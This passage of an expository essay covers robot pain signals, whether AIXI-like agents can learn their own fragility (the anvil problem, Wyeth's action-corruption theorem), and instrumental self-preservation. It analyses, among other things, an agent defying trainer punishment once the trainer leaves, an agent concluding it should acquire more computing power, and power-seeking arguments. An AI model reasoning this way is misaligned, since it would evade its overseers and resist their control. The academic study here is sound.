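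Babayeva and colleagues covered an industrial arm with ten pressure-sensitive pads. Their software converts the rise in a pad's pressure into a pain level between 0 and 1, which stays at 0 below 6 hectopascals (hPa) and reaches 0.35 at 12 hPa and 1 at 20 hPa. Any level above 0 makes the arm interrupt its task and withdraw. Fifteen people tried three versions of the arm's withdrawal and felt safest with the simplest, in which the arm made the same movement wherever they touched it. The study measured people's impressions rather than damage to the arm.

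The arm does not learn from its pain. The researchers chose the pressure thresholds by hand, and after each withdrawal the arm returns to its earlier position and continues the task, even if a swinging hook hit it there. Babayeva and colleagues note that other researchers have used artificial neural networks to let robots learn associations with pain and predict injury.

Fixed thresholds can also become wrong. According to *Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics* (2024), pain sensors in animals adjust to their surroundings, while artificial ones with fixed responses may respond wrongly to hazards when conditions change. For example, a robot's worn elbow joint might need to signal pain at a load that was harmless when the joint was new.

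Maass and colleagues used simulated evolution to design the sensors instead. Their simulated agent lays bricks and has a knee with 64 artificial sensors that monitor stress, strain and shear. Each sensor responds when its own weighted mixture of these quantities passes a threshold, and the response then fades gradually. Together the sensors produce one risk signal, which is fed to a policy trained by reinforcement learning that loses reward when the signal is high. The evolutionary algorithm scores each sensor design by how well the trained agent works and how little damage it suffers, and adjusts the design over 20 generations.

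The complete system had an average task score of 0.166, compared with 0.012 for hand-designed sensors and −0.024 for an agent without the risk signal. Part of the risk signal measures how far the knee's behaviour departs from that predicted for a healthy knee. Without that part, cumulative damage was 4.01, compared with −0.045 for the complete system. Damage in the model cannot be negative, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

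Agents without a memory of past injuries scored about as well at age 20 as the complete system did on average, and considerably better at age 60, but they had a high rate of false alarms. The policy controlled only how hard to work, so it couldn't switch to a kind of work that was easier on the knee.

### Remembering what hurt

In a later solo study, run entirely in simulation, Maass lets the agent switch tasks. The agent is a floor layer who starts work at 16 and can continue until 65. Each year, it divides its time among eight kinds of working day that differ in pay and knee load. It picks the best-paid mix whose expected pain stays below a limit. Its career ends when its knee is too worn to deliver a minimum output.

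The agent feels pain from a kind of work only while doing it, and at first expects untried work to be painless. So when kneeling starts to hurt too much, it moves to the best-paid work it hasn't tried, which may not be the gentlest. In the simulation it moves to laying carpet, which has a load of 75, compared with 90 for kneeling. The agent has to remember how much each kind of work hurt to gradually find a mix that its knee can tolerate.

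Maass ran 2,000 simulated knees, each with a different hidden resistance to wear, and compared several ways of using the same knee.

| How the agent works | Average age at end of career | Average career output |
|---|---|---|
| At full effort, feeling nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain but remembers only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

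Feeling and remembering pain added 4.4 years on average, of which about 3.4 came from remembering. The agent with almost no memory went back to heavy work 6.6 times in an average career, because the pain faded whenever it stopped doing that work. The agent with a lasting memory never went back. An agent that could not remember even the latest period gained nothing, because it had always forgotten the pain by the time it chose the next year's work.

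With pain and memory, 69.3% of the knees lasted longer, and no agent had a shorter career. The other knees would have lasted until 65 without them. The effect on output was less consistent, and 23.1% of the agents produced less over their careers.

The comparison favours pain because the agent without it has no information about which work is gentle. An agent that spared its knee from the first day worked even longer, although it produced less. Maass excludes this agent as a baseline because a newcomer to the trade wouldn't know which work is gentle, but a robot's designers might well know. When he trained agents across many simulated lives so they could learn a good schedule in advance, pain and memory added only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54.

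Two other results limit the claim. When Maass imposed a rule capping kneeling for every worker, the agent with pain and memory lost an average of 1.02 years, and 43.6% of careers became shorter. He does not adopt this version because he thinks the measured amount of kneeling partly reflects workers protecting themselves. In a separate test with trained agents, those without lasting traces of pain had slightly longer careers than those with the full system, contrary to his prediction. He suspects they learned more easily because they had fewer inputs.

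Memory also shortened the life of a simulated care robot that lifts patients until its safety certification lapses. The robot lasted an average of 51.5 months without a pain signal, 167.5 with constant caution, and 323.3 with a pain signal. Adding memory to the pain signal reduced this to 289.2 months. The robot can calculate the strain of every activity from its motor readings, including activities it has never tried, so it doesn't need to remember which ones caused pain signals. Memory only made it overprotective, and its output fell from 150.8 to 136.1.

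### When a pain signal pays

Maass identifies three conditions for a pain signal to be useful. The threat must be unpredictable for the individual, avoidable with little loss, and very harmful if ignored. He proves in a simplified model that if any of these conditions fails, the agent's best policy does not use the signal for protection.

In that model, a first injury makes further injuries more likely during heavy work. Switching to light work then pays if

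c < (p₂ − p₁) × L

where c is the output the agent gives up per step, p₂ and p₁ are the chances of another injury during heavy and light work, and L is the cost of an injury.

Suppose the workshop robot strains its elbow. Lifting heavy parts now has a 2% chance per hour of breaking the elbow, while lifting light parts has a 0.5% chance. A broken elbow would keep the robot from sorting 400 parts. Switching to light parts prevents an expected loss of 0.015 × 400 = 6 parts an hour. If the switch also means sorting three fewer parts an hour, the expected net gain is three parts an hour.

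The advantage disappears if switching means sorting ten fewer parts an hour, because avoiding the threat then sacrifices too much output. It also disappears if a technician can replace the elbow in a few minutes and the robot sorts only 40 fewer parts as a result, because switching would then save only 0.6 parts an hour. If every elbow of this model broke after exactly 10,000 heavy lifts, the robot could count its lifts and would not need to feel anything.

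Maass's simulated rover comes close to that last case, because its wear follows predictably from its load. Pain and caution together added 195.8 months to its life, but caution alone accounted for 181.2 of them. He also simulated a fleet of machines that meets all three conditions. Each machine has a hidden vulnerability to one of eight kinds of work, which are all about equally productive. One incident makes others more likely, and the third destroys the machine. Trained agents with pain and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 55% without the pain signal and 53% without memory. Maass recorded the prediction before building this simulation, which makes the result more convincing, but he also designed the fleet to meet the conditions.

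### A crate that gives no warning

A pain signal can be useless even when a danger, such as a falling crate, meets all three conditions. The robot can't predict when a crate will fall, moving a few metres takes little effort, and being crushed would destroy it. But if the first crate destroys the robot's computer, the signal comes too late for the robot to learn from it. Maass does not claim that his three conditions are sufficient. In his fleet, a machine survives its first incident and can use the memory of it to avoid the next.

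The robot has to react before a falling crate touches it, because a faster reflex after contact would barely help. A crate that falls three metres lands at about 7.7 metres per second. The skin on Babayeva and colleagues' arm delivers about 25 readings a second, so a crate moving at that speed would travel 31 cm between readings.

Intrinsic fear could make it do so, but only with a large enough fear radius. The crate takes about 0.78 seconds to fall. If the robot acts ten times a second, a radius of seven steps covers only states in which the crate is already falling. Fear that begins then is too late for a robot that needs two seconds to drive clear. Lipton and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments: when the radius was too small, the fear network flagged only states where the catastrophe was already inevitable, and the method did not seem to help.

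A radius of 50 steps would also cover the time before the fall, when the robot is parked under a loaded crane. The network could then learn to associate the place with danger. But it would overestimate the danger, because half its training examples come from just before a catastrophe. Suppose the robot was under the crane in all of those examples and in 10% of the safe ones. If the network's output depends only on location, the spot's fear score will be 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, even if a crate falls only once a year. Engineers could lower λ to compensate, but they would need to know how often crates fall.

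The examples would also have to come from a simulator or from the records of other robots. A technician who knows about the crane could instead keep the robot away from it, and the robot could learn where to work without a crate falling.

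## Whether an agent that reasons from outside the world can learn that it is breakable

A technician's warning about the crane is useful only if the robot can understand what would happen to it if its computer were crushed. Some critics of AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every computable environment, think it could never understand this, whatever evidence it received. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher and writer, claimed that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened. In his view, AIXI cannot conceive of an outside event changing how it computes, so it would treat dropping the anvil as another experiment that might bring a reward.

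He made the same claim about AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each one for at most t steps before every action.

### The anvil argument

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, develops Yudkowsky's claim as a dialogue between himself and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. He starts with AIXI's hypotheses, which are programs that turn actions into percepts. Only actions and percepts pass between the agent and the world, and no program AIXI considers can contain AIXI's own reasoning, because the programs are computable and AIXI is not. AIXItl is computable, but it has to run about 2ˡ programs for t steps each. If l is 20, it needs about a million times more computation than any of its hypotheses may use.

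Bensinger concludes that AIXI will always expect to keep choosing actions based on its memories, whatever happens to the machine that stores them. It could have a detailed model of that machine and still not expect damage to the machine to affect its choices.

Even with this blind spot, AIXI would drop the anvil on itself only if some hypothesis promised a reward for doing so and AIXI gave that hypothesis enough weight to make the experiment worthwhile. This premise may not hold, because AIXI does not have to test everything. Cohen and colleagues' simplified Bayesian agent stopped trying its uncertain action once the expected reward was too low. Wyeth (2025), announcing *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reported that he could not find a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. The anvil argument does not prove that AIXI would destroy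 itself, though it does give a reason to doubt that AIXI would protect itself.

### What AIXI can and cannot represent

AIXI values an action by looking ahead to its horizon. For a horizon of two steps, the calculation is

value = max over a₁ of the average of [r₁ + max over a₂ of the average of r₂]

where a₁ and a₂ are the two actions, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that follow, and the averages are over the percepts that might arrive. The second "max" means that AIXI values its first action on the assumption that it will also choose the best second action.

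Suppose the workshop robot runs AIXI and must press one of two buttons at each step. The right button gives a reward of 1 and the left gives 0. An operation on the robot's computer would make it press buttons at random, so its total reward over the next 100 steps would be about 50. If AIXI assumes the buttons work normally, its formula gives 100 for those steps, because the formula takes the higher reward at every step.

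But AIXI can also describe the same future with a program in which, after the operation, the arm ignores AIXI's commands and presses buttons at random. AIXI's choices make no difference in that world, so the formula gives 50. Although AIXI cannot represent the laws of physics rewriting its policy, it can represent its actions losing their effect, which would be enough to make it avoid the operation. It can also represent a dead camera, a jammed arm and, as Martin and colleagues showed in their work on death, a stream of percepts that ends.

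Bensinger argues that AIXI's experience would not give such programs enough weight before the anvil falls. He considers adding a special symbol for death, or using programs that halt, but objects that such a program needs an extra rule that has never yet applied. If the rule takes 12 bits to write, the program starts with 1/4,096 of the weight of an otherwise identical program without it. Both programs fit the past equally well, so the ratio never changes.

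Xia answers that a good predictor would expect the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 to continue with 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that an agent's memories, unlike that sequence, are a complicated mixture of good and bad moments in which every run of zeros so far has ended.

His reply assumes that permanent silence needs a special rule, which may not be true. AIXI might find a short program that simulates the physics of the workshop and reads the robot's percepts from the voltages in certain wires. The simulated physics would already include how a falling anvil damages those wires. If the voltages dropped to zero permanently, and zero voltage meant zero reward, AIXI would expect no reward after the anvil fell, and the program would need no extra bits to predict this.

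However, this prediction depends on how the program reads the percepts. Another program might read the voltages at the fixed points in space where the wires were. If the wires have never moved, both programs fit the record perfectly. After the wires are crushed and scattered, the second program would keep reading percepts from whatever occupies those points, so AIXI might expect its experiences to continue.

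Bensinger wants agents to have explicit beliefs, which he calls bridge hypotheses, about how their percepts correspond to physical states. He acknowledges that the idea is still informal and might have flaws of its own. The two reading rules suggest that AIXI can already consider something similar inside its programs, but not a rule that connects physical states to its own choices.

### Rewards that warn of danger

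Xia suggests changing AIXI's behaviour without changing its hypotheses. A person could watch AIXI and lower its reward whenever it lifted an anvil or approached a cliff. AIXI would learn to avoid these things without understanding death.

Bensinger objects that the rewards would teach AIXI what its trainers consider dangerous. If AIXI expected them to overlook an unfamiliar danger, it would expect no punishment and have no reason to avoid it. A small punishment might also fail to outweigh a large imagined reward. Suppose AIXI earns 0.5 per step and has 1,000 steps to go. It gives a 2% probability to the idea that jumping off a cliff would raise its reward to 1 per step, and otherwise expects the jump to change nothing. The expected gain from jumping is

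0.02 × (1,000 − 500) = 10

so a total punishment of 5 would not stop it. Bensinger suggests that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect, which is 1,000 in this case. In fact, anything above 10 would be enough here, although the figure would rise to 450 if AIXI were 90% sure of the reward.

AIXI may also notice that the punishments come only when the trainer's hand is near the button. If the trainer has left and AIXI sees only a one in ten chance of a punishment of 50, it expects to lose 5 and jumps. An agent that expected zero reward after the jump would not need punishment, because jumping would be worth only 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, while staying would be worth 500.

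Sensors in the robot's body could avoid the problem of the absent trainer, because a heat sensor that lowers the reward near a fire works whether or not anybody is watching. AIXI also gives simpler programs more weight, which helps because "the closer the fire, the lower the reward" is simpler than the same rule with an exception for a pot of gold in the flames. But neither a sensor nor a trainer helps with a danger that gives no warning.

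Xia's more extreme proposal is to give AIXI terrible experiences in a simulation before it receives its body. AIXI might then expect those experiences to return if its body were destroyed. Bensinger doubts that this false belief would stay confined to dangerous situations. If AIXI could test the belief, it might find it false, and if it were too frightened to do so, the fear might make it avoid harmless things too.

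### The laptop that might be the agent

Another reply to the anvil argument doesn't require a trainer. Suppose AIXI runs on a laptop and controls a robot in the same room. The robot finds the laptop and changes a bit in its memory, and AIXI's view of the room turns blue. After many such experiments, AIXI should conclude that it is the laptop, or at least that its experiences depend on the laptop. It would then keep anvils away from the laptop.

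This is a good argument about AIXI's percepts. A program in which the laptop's memory determines what AIXI sees will predict the blue image better than one in which the laptop is another object. AIXI might also find the memory that holds its reward. It would then have a reason to protect that memory even if it had no concept of itself.

The argument is weaker for the circuits that compute AIXI's actions. Suppose the robot changes a bit in those circuits, and the laptop sends the command "left" when AIXI would have chosen "right". AIXI's history records the action "left". Its programs take actions as inputs from outside, so they do not need the laptop's circuits to explain why the action was "left". To AIXI, those circuits seem only to use power and heat the memory that holds its reward, so it might carefully remove them.

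More detailed knowledge could therefore make AIXI more likely to damage itself. An agent that treated the laptop as a sealed box that had to stay switched on would leave the circuits alone. AIXI's defenders can reply that a computable agent must always treat part of itself as a sealed box, because it cannot predict its own output without computing it. But this protects the agent only if it knows which part of the world the box is.

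Bensinger discusses a similar case, in which a scanner reads the state of every transistor in AIXItl's hardware and sends the results to AIXItl as percepts. He accepts that AIXItl could learn to predict the readings, but it would still plan as if its future actions came from intact memories.

### People who believed in souls

Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI, has long argued that it would not drop the anvil. He points out that for much of history people believed in immaterial souls and mostly avoided injury anyway, so a false theory of how the mind relates to the body need not lead to self-destruction.

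This is true of people, but pain, a fear of heights, and parents who watch over them in childhood also protect them. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, whatever they believe about souls. Hutter's comparison therefore supports giving AIXI pain signals and a careful upbringing, but it does not show that AIXI would learn to protect itself without them.

Belief in a soul can also lead people to draw the wrong conclusion from partial damage. Bensinger mentions people who accept that a brain injury impairs the mind, yet think that destroying the brain sets the mind free. AIXI might similarly learn that a damaged motor makes its actions less effective, and still expect to act on the world in some other way after its whole body is destroyed.

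People found strong evidence that thinking depends on the brain partly by seeing that interfering with a brain changes its owner's behaviour. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, discussed with Hutter whether AIXI could make the same discovery. They disagreed for some time before realising that they had made different assumptions about what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

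### Recomputing past choices

AIXI's definition determines what it does only in histories that its own choices could have produced. In the usual extension to other histories, AIXI takes the recorded actions as given, updates its beliefs on the percepts that followed, and makes the best choice from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly, where the friend's poor choices are not evidence about the rules of the game.

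Suppose engineers put electrodes into the machine that runs AIXI, and the machine carries out "left" when AIXI's policy chose "right". Interference that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one is called *action corruption*. The usual extension records "left" as if AIXI had chosen it, so AIXI has no record of the discrepancy and cannot learn what caused it.

Wyeth proposes an alternative that ignores the recorded actions. Before each action, the agent goes back to the beginning and recomputes what AIXI would have chosen, given the percepts that actually arrived. Writing e₁ and e₂ for the first two percepts, the recomputed choices are

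a*₁ = AIXI's choice at the start

a*₂ = AIXI's choice after a*₁, e₁

a*₃ = AIXI's choice after a*₁, e₁, a*₂, e₂

and so on. The agent then does whatever AIXI would do after this recomputed history. To detect corruption, it also has to perceive what its body really did, for example through a camera pointed at its arm. It can then compare each recomputed choice with the movement it saw.

To state Wyeth's theorem, let π(a) be the probability that a policy chooses action a, and let f(a′ | a) be the probability that interference turns a into a′. Both may depend on what has happened so far. The *corrupted policy* carries out a′ with probability

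P(a′) = sum over a of f(a′ | a) × π(a)

For example, if the policy always chooses "right" and the interference reverses 80% of its choices, the corrupted policy carries out "left" with probability 0.8.

The same interference can instead be part of the environment. Let μ be the original environment. The extended environment μ_f receives an action a, turns it into a′ with probability f(a′ | a), and then responds as μ would to a′. A video game player could face μ_f if somebody had tampered with the cable between the controller and the console.

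Wyeth proves that, for every sequence of percepts,

P(percepts for the corrupted recomputing agent in μ) = P(percepts for uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f)

The proof uses the fact that the percepts completely determine the recomputed choices. On both sides, the probability of the percepts is a sum over every sequence of actions that the machine might have carried out. Each term is the probability that f turned the recomputed choices into those actions, multiplied by the probability that μ responded to those actions with those percepts. The terms are the same on both sides, so the sums are equal.

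The two agents therefore have the same expected reward. If μ and f are computable, μ_f is one of the environments that AIXI considers. Wyeth interprets this to mean that the recomputing agent deals optimally with computable action corruption, in the sense that it does as well as AIXI would if it faced the interference from outside the world. The agent therefore also has AIXI's weaknesses, including that it can learn about f only from interference that it survives.

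### Three steps with a magnet

Suppose the recomputing agent controls the robot with two buttons and already knows that the right button gives a reward of 1 and the left button gives 0. It sees an engineer place a magnet beside its computer before the second step and remove the magnet before the third.

| Step | Magnet | Recomputed choice | Action carried out | What the camera shows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
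| 1 | Absent | Right | Right | Right button pressed | 1 |
| 2 | Present | Right | Left | Left button pressed | 0 |
| 3 | Absent | Right | Right | Right button pressed | 1 |

The agent considers two hypotheses. In the first, the arm always has a 99% chance of pressing the button that the agent chose. The second is the same except that the magnet reverses 80% of the agent's choices. If the second takes four more bits to describe, its odds start at 1 to 16.

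Steps 1 and 3 don't change the odds, because what the camera showed was equally probable under both hypotheses. At step 2 the agent's recomputed choice was "right" and the camera showed the left button. This has a probability of 0.8 under the magnet hypothesis and 0.01 under the other, so the odds in favor of the magnet hypothesis increase by a factor of 80, to 5 to 1, or a probability of about 0.83. If the magnet came back for a fourth step, the agent would choose "left", because it would expect the arm to then press the right button about two times in three.

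The usual extension of AIXI reaches the opposite conclusion from the same events. It records that it chose "left" at step 2 and saw the left button pressed. This outcome has a probability of 0.2 if the magnet usually reverses choices, and 0.99 under the other hypothesis. The agent therefore lowers the odds of the magnet hypothesis to about 1 to 79, counting the corruption as evidence against the hypothesis that explains it.

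The example also illustrates the theorem. If the magnet hypothesis is true, the corrupted agent receives the three percepts in the table with a probability of 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.78. An uncorrupted AIXI that chose "right" three times in the extended environment would receive them with the same probability.

### From the magnet to the anvil

Wyeth's argument that AIXI can generalize from the magnet to the anvil depends on its preference for simple programs. The engineers teach the agent about the outside world and also interfere with its machine in many harmless ways. A program with a separate rule for each kind of interference would be longer than one that used the physics the agent has already learned, along with a description of its machine, to predict how each kind changes its actions. The shorter program would also predict that dropping an anvil on the machine would corrupt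 all the agent's later actions and perhaps leave it with no reward forever, so the agent would strongly prefer not to drop it.

The agent never comes to believe that its machine produces its choices. It learns only to predict when the physical world will override them. This might seem unstable, because the machine also produces the agent's actions when nobody interferes, so the agent could conclude that physics determines everything its body does and that its choices never matter.

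Wyeth thinks this is unlikely because the machine's normal output is very hard to predict from physics. Suppose a physical model gives each action a probability of 0.7, while the hypothesis that the arm does what the agent chose gives it a probability of 1. After 20 steps, the odds of the physical model relative to that hypothesis have fallen by a factor of about 1,250. The physical model predicts better during interference, so the agent should learn to use it then and the other hypothesis the rest of the time. Wyeth expects the agent to believe that it has free will when its choices control the arm, and not during interference.

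This last part is an informal argument. The equivalence theorem guarantees that the agent will do as well as AIXI would in the extended environment, but not that AIXI would find the right physical model in time.

### The limits of recomputing

The agent needs to experience some harmless interference with its machine before it encounters anything fatal. Wyeth suspects, though he is not certain, that it could not learn that it is part of the world just by observing that computers exist. He can't think of a case where this limitation would cause trouble in practice. The agent would still depend on engineers who know how to interfere safely, much as Cohen and colleagues' cautious agent, Mentee, depends on its mentor.

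If the engineers remove every magnet after a minute, the record will fit the hypothesis that corruption always ends, so the agent might expect to recover from the anvil. The engineers could reduce this risk by also causing some minor permanent damage, such as disconnecting a wire to disable one finger.

Recomputing also relies on an accurate record of past percepts. Bensinger objects to training by interference because an agent might tamper with its memory and then forget doing so. Wyeth's theorem does not remove this difficulty, because its f changes the agent's actions but leaves the recomputation and the record of percepts intact. A real anvil would destroy those too. The recomputing agent treats this as a future where it keeps choosing perfectly but its choices have no effect. That is false, but it may be enough to make the agent avoid the anvil.

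Wyeth raises a harder problem about real systems. No machine can run AIXI exactly, so a physical agent would recompute its past choices with an approximation that improves with more computing power. Suppose a robot chose to repair a gripper on Monday. On Tuesday engineers give it a faster computer, and it calculates that it should have replaced the gripper. Nobody interfered on Monday, but the recomputed choice differs from what the robot did, so it may interpret its own mistake as corruption.

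The robot might then notice that corruption seems to become rarer as its computer gets faster, and conclude that it should acquire more computing power. Wyeth considers this possible under some methods of approximation but has not been able to prove it. The recomputing is also slow, because the agent has to go over its whole past before every action. After 1,000 steps, that takes about 1,000 times as long as a single choice.

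### Predicting actions and percepts together

The recomputing agent still treats its own choices as coming from outside the world. A more direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its actions just as it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call *joint AIXI*, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates the whole history, including the agent's actions. When the agent acts, programs that predicted the action gain weight, so the agent's behaviour becomes evidence about the world.

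They show that joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn a very simple rule. In one example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses include a program that copies each action into the reward. If that program takes 10 bits, ordinary AIXI will always give the full sequence of rewards a probability of at least 1/1,024. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI gives the rewards a probability that falls to zero. However often it has seen the rule hold, it will at some later step again give the correct reward a probability clearly below 1.

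An adversary builds these sequences from the predictor's own forecasts, picking each action to make the next reward hard to predict. No computer program could generate such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary because AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, so they have no guarantee about what those choices will be. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself, so they do not know whether it would fail in practice.

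Wyeth and Hutter repair part of the problem by scaling up the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, which can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues used the same scaling to construct a safe version of a risky environment. In the copying example, the lasting shortfall is missing probability, not belief in the wrong reward, so scaling removes it in the long run. The scaled predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop. It is not yet known whether it also learns environments with an element of chance.

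Scaling has a drawback for an agent that can break, because it removes the missing probability, the part of AIXI's prediction that can represent the end of its percepts. The scaled predictor would have to represent death in another way, such as a state with zero reward forever.

Predicting its own actions also does not make joint AIXI assess damage realistically. It plans by choosing the best policy for the environment it expects, so it still assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step. It might correctly predict that it would act randomly after an operation on its computer, but ignore that prediction when judging whether the operation would be bad.

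### Agents that can include themselves

AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses because it is harder to compute than any of them. A *reflective oracle* removes this mismatch. It answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Such a program could cause a contradiction by querying the oracle about whether it will probably output 1, then doing the opposite of what the answer predicts. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

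With such an oracle, AIXI's hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embedding AIXI, partly because an algorithm can approximate one such oracle more and more closely over time. But the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, and they do not know how it would reason about improving itself. Many reflective oracles are also possible, and researchers have not agreed on how to choose one.

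Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle learns the copying rule that can defeat the ordinary predictor. It also learns rules that involve chance, even if no computable process generates the rest of the sequence. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The oracle places this hypothesis in the class the predictor considers, so the hypothesis can outperform the predictor by only a limited amount in total. If the rule and the fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, the predictor's forecasts will miss the correct probability by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence. The result concerns prediction and does not establish what an agent using the predictor would do about an anvil.

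*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest value given what it expects itself to do afterwards. In the example with two buttons, ordinary AIXI valued the 100 steps after the operation at 100. If Self-AIXI had learned that the operation would make it press buttons at random, it would value the same steps at 50.

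But Self-AIXI has to learn this first, and its beliefs about its policy start out independent of its beliefs about its environment. Seeing an anvil crush another computer would teach it about computers in its environment, but it is unclear how this would change its beliefs about its own policy.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took embedding furthest in 2012 with their model of space-time embedded intelligence. In its most extreme version, the agent is a pattern of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Anything the universe does to those bits can change or erase the agent, so the model covers every way the agent is vulnerable. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embedding, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

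Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also start from Demski and Garrabrant's view of the agent as part of its world. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include both the agent and its surroundings, so an agent's actions and its surroundings can provide evidence about each other. If the true universe is among those the agent considers, the agent's predictions of what happens converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of universes that meets this condition.

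Their agents also favour simple universes, and a universe is simpler to describe if its agents share parts of their programs. The agents should therefore expect that "similar agents behave similarly in similar situations". Bensinger thought AIXI could not reason this way, because it would never see itself as one mind among many. A reader of his dialogue asked why two identical agents could not recognise each other. One reply was that if one agent were destroyed, the survivor would still receive percepts, and the destruction would be just another input to it. The reader then imagined several AIXItl agents that could read one another's percepts. If an anvil fell on one and its percepts turned to garbage, the others might infer that anvils were dangerous to them too.

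The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe seem better able to make this inference, because they can give weight to universes in which the same kind of machine runs both agents. Meulemans and colleagues apply the idea to cooperation between agents and do not study damage. Their convergence result covers only what actually happens to an agent, so an agent that has never been under an anvil would still have to judge the danger from what happened to others and how similar it thinks they are.

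## How known vulnerability leads to self-protection as a means

Suppose the workshop robot has learned, from a technician or from the wrecks of similar machines, that a falling crate would destroy its computer. This belief gives it a reason to move only if being destroyed would hinder something it is trying to do. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents with a wide range of goals would have such a reason, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the argument. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* summarises their claim that an agent, whatever its ultimate goals, will probably also want to survive, because it is more likely to achieve them while it is alive. Bostrom calls means that serve a wide range of goals *convergent*, and his list of them also includes keeping one's present goals, improving oneself, developing technology and acquiring resources.

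### The premises

Applied to a robot and a dangerous event, the argument has four premises:

1. The robot has a goal that future events affect.
2. The robot believes that the event would disable it.
3. A disabled robot would serve the goal worse than a working one.
4. Avoiding the event costs the goal less than it saves.

If all four conditions hold, and the robot does what it expects will best serve its goal, it will avoid the event. Survival is only a means to that goal, so the robot would stop protecting itself if doing so no longer helped.

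Learning that it can be damaged gives a robot only the second premise of the argument for self-protection. Its goal comes from its designers or its training. It also needs beliefs about whether that goal would be met without it and how much time or energy a detour would take, but these concern parts, routes and spare machines, not its own fragility.

### One goal and three choices

Suppose the robot's goal is for as many parts as possible to reach the far end of the workshop today. A safe route would let it deliver 10. A shortcut under the crane would let it deliver 11, but there is a 20% chance that a crate will disable it before it delivers any.

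| What the robot believes | Safe route | Route under the crane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crane is harmless | 10 | 11 | Crane |
| There is a 20% risk, and nobody will replace the robot | 10 | 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 | Safe |
| There is a 20% risk, and a spare robot would then deliver 9 | 10 | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 9 = 10.6 | Crane |

The goal is the same in all three cases. Without a spare, the robot delivers one fewer part by taking the safe route but avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 parts. With the spare, the safe route still means one fewer part but avoids an expected loss of only 0.2 × (11 − 9) = 0.4, so the fourth premise is false. The robot would also take the shortcut without a spare if the risk were below 1 in 11, or about 9%. At a risk of 20%, it would take the shortcut with any spare that could deliver more than six parts.

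An observer who saw the robot drive under the crane could not tell whether it was unaware of the danger or was relying on the spare.

The form of the goal matters too. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Without a spare, taking the safe route instead of the shortcut raises the expected number of parts delivered from 8.8 to 10, but lowers the chance of delivering 11 from 80% to zero. If an order were worthless with fewer than 11 parts, a robot that wanted to fill it would take the shortcut despite knowing the risk.

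### The cost of staying safe

Bostrom argues that intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would help with most goals. Gallow rejects this inference. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly says that money would serve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

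Both examples are objections to the premise that an agent loses less by avoiding the event than it saves. Some defenders of the argument reply that a superintelligent agent would lose little by doing almost anything. Gallow answers that a loss is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say that an agent's losses are small without assuming something about its desires.

The objection is weak when a precaution takes little time and gets stronger as the time increases. Moving three metres takes the workshop robot a few seconds, which matters little for almost any task it might have. But suppose the safe route still carries a 1% risk of some other accident. A steel roof would remove that risk, but building it would take as long as delivering three parts. The robot would give up three deliveries to avoid an expected loss of 0.1, so it would not build the roof.

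Thorstad mainly discusses a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue some means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A robot's decision to detour around a crane is not evidence for that claim. The four premises justify self-protection only to the extent that it helps the robot achieve its goal.

### Rewards below zero

Whether a disabled robot serves its goal worse can depend on where its designers put zero on the reward scale. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its environment exactly, including which actions would kill it. An action certain to kill the agent at once has a value of zero, because no rewards follow it. They assume that at least one available action has a value other than zero.

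Whether a reward-maximizing agent protects itself depends on its rewards, even when it knows the same facts about its vulnerability. Death has a value of zero if the agent receives no rewards afterward. If no reward is ever negative, the agent will not choose certain death when another action could earn it a positive reward. If every reward is negative, every action that might keep the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent chooses death.

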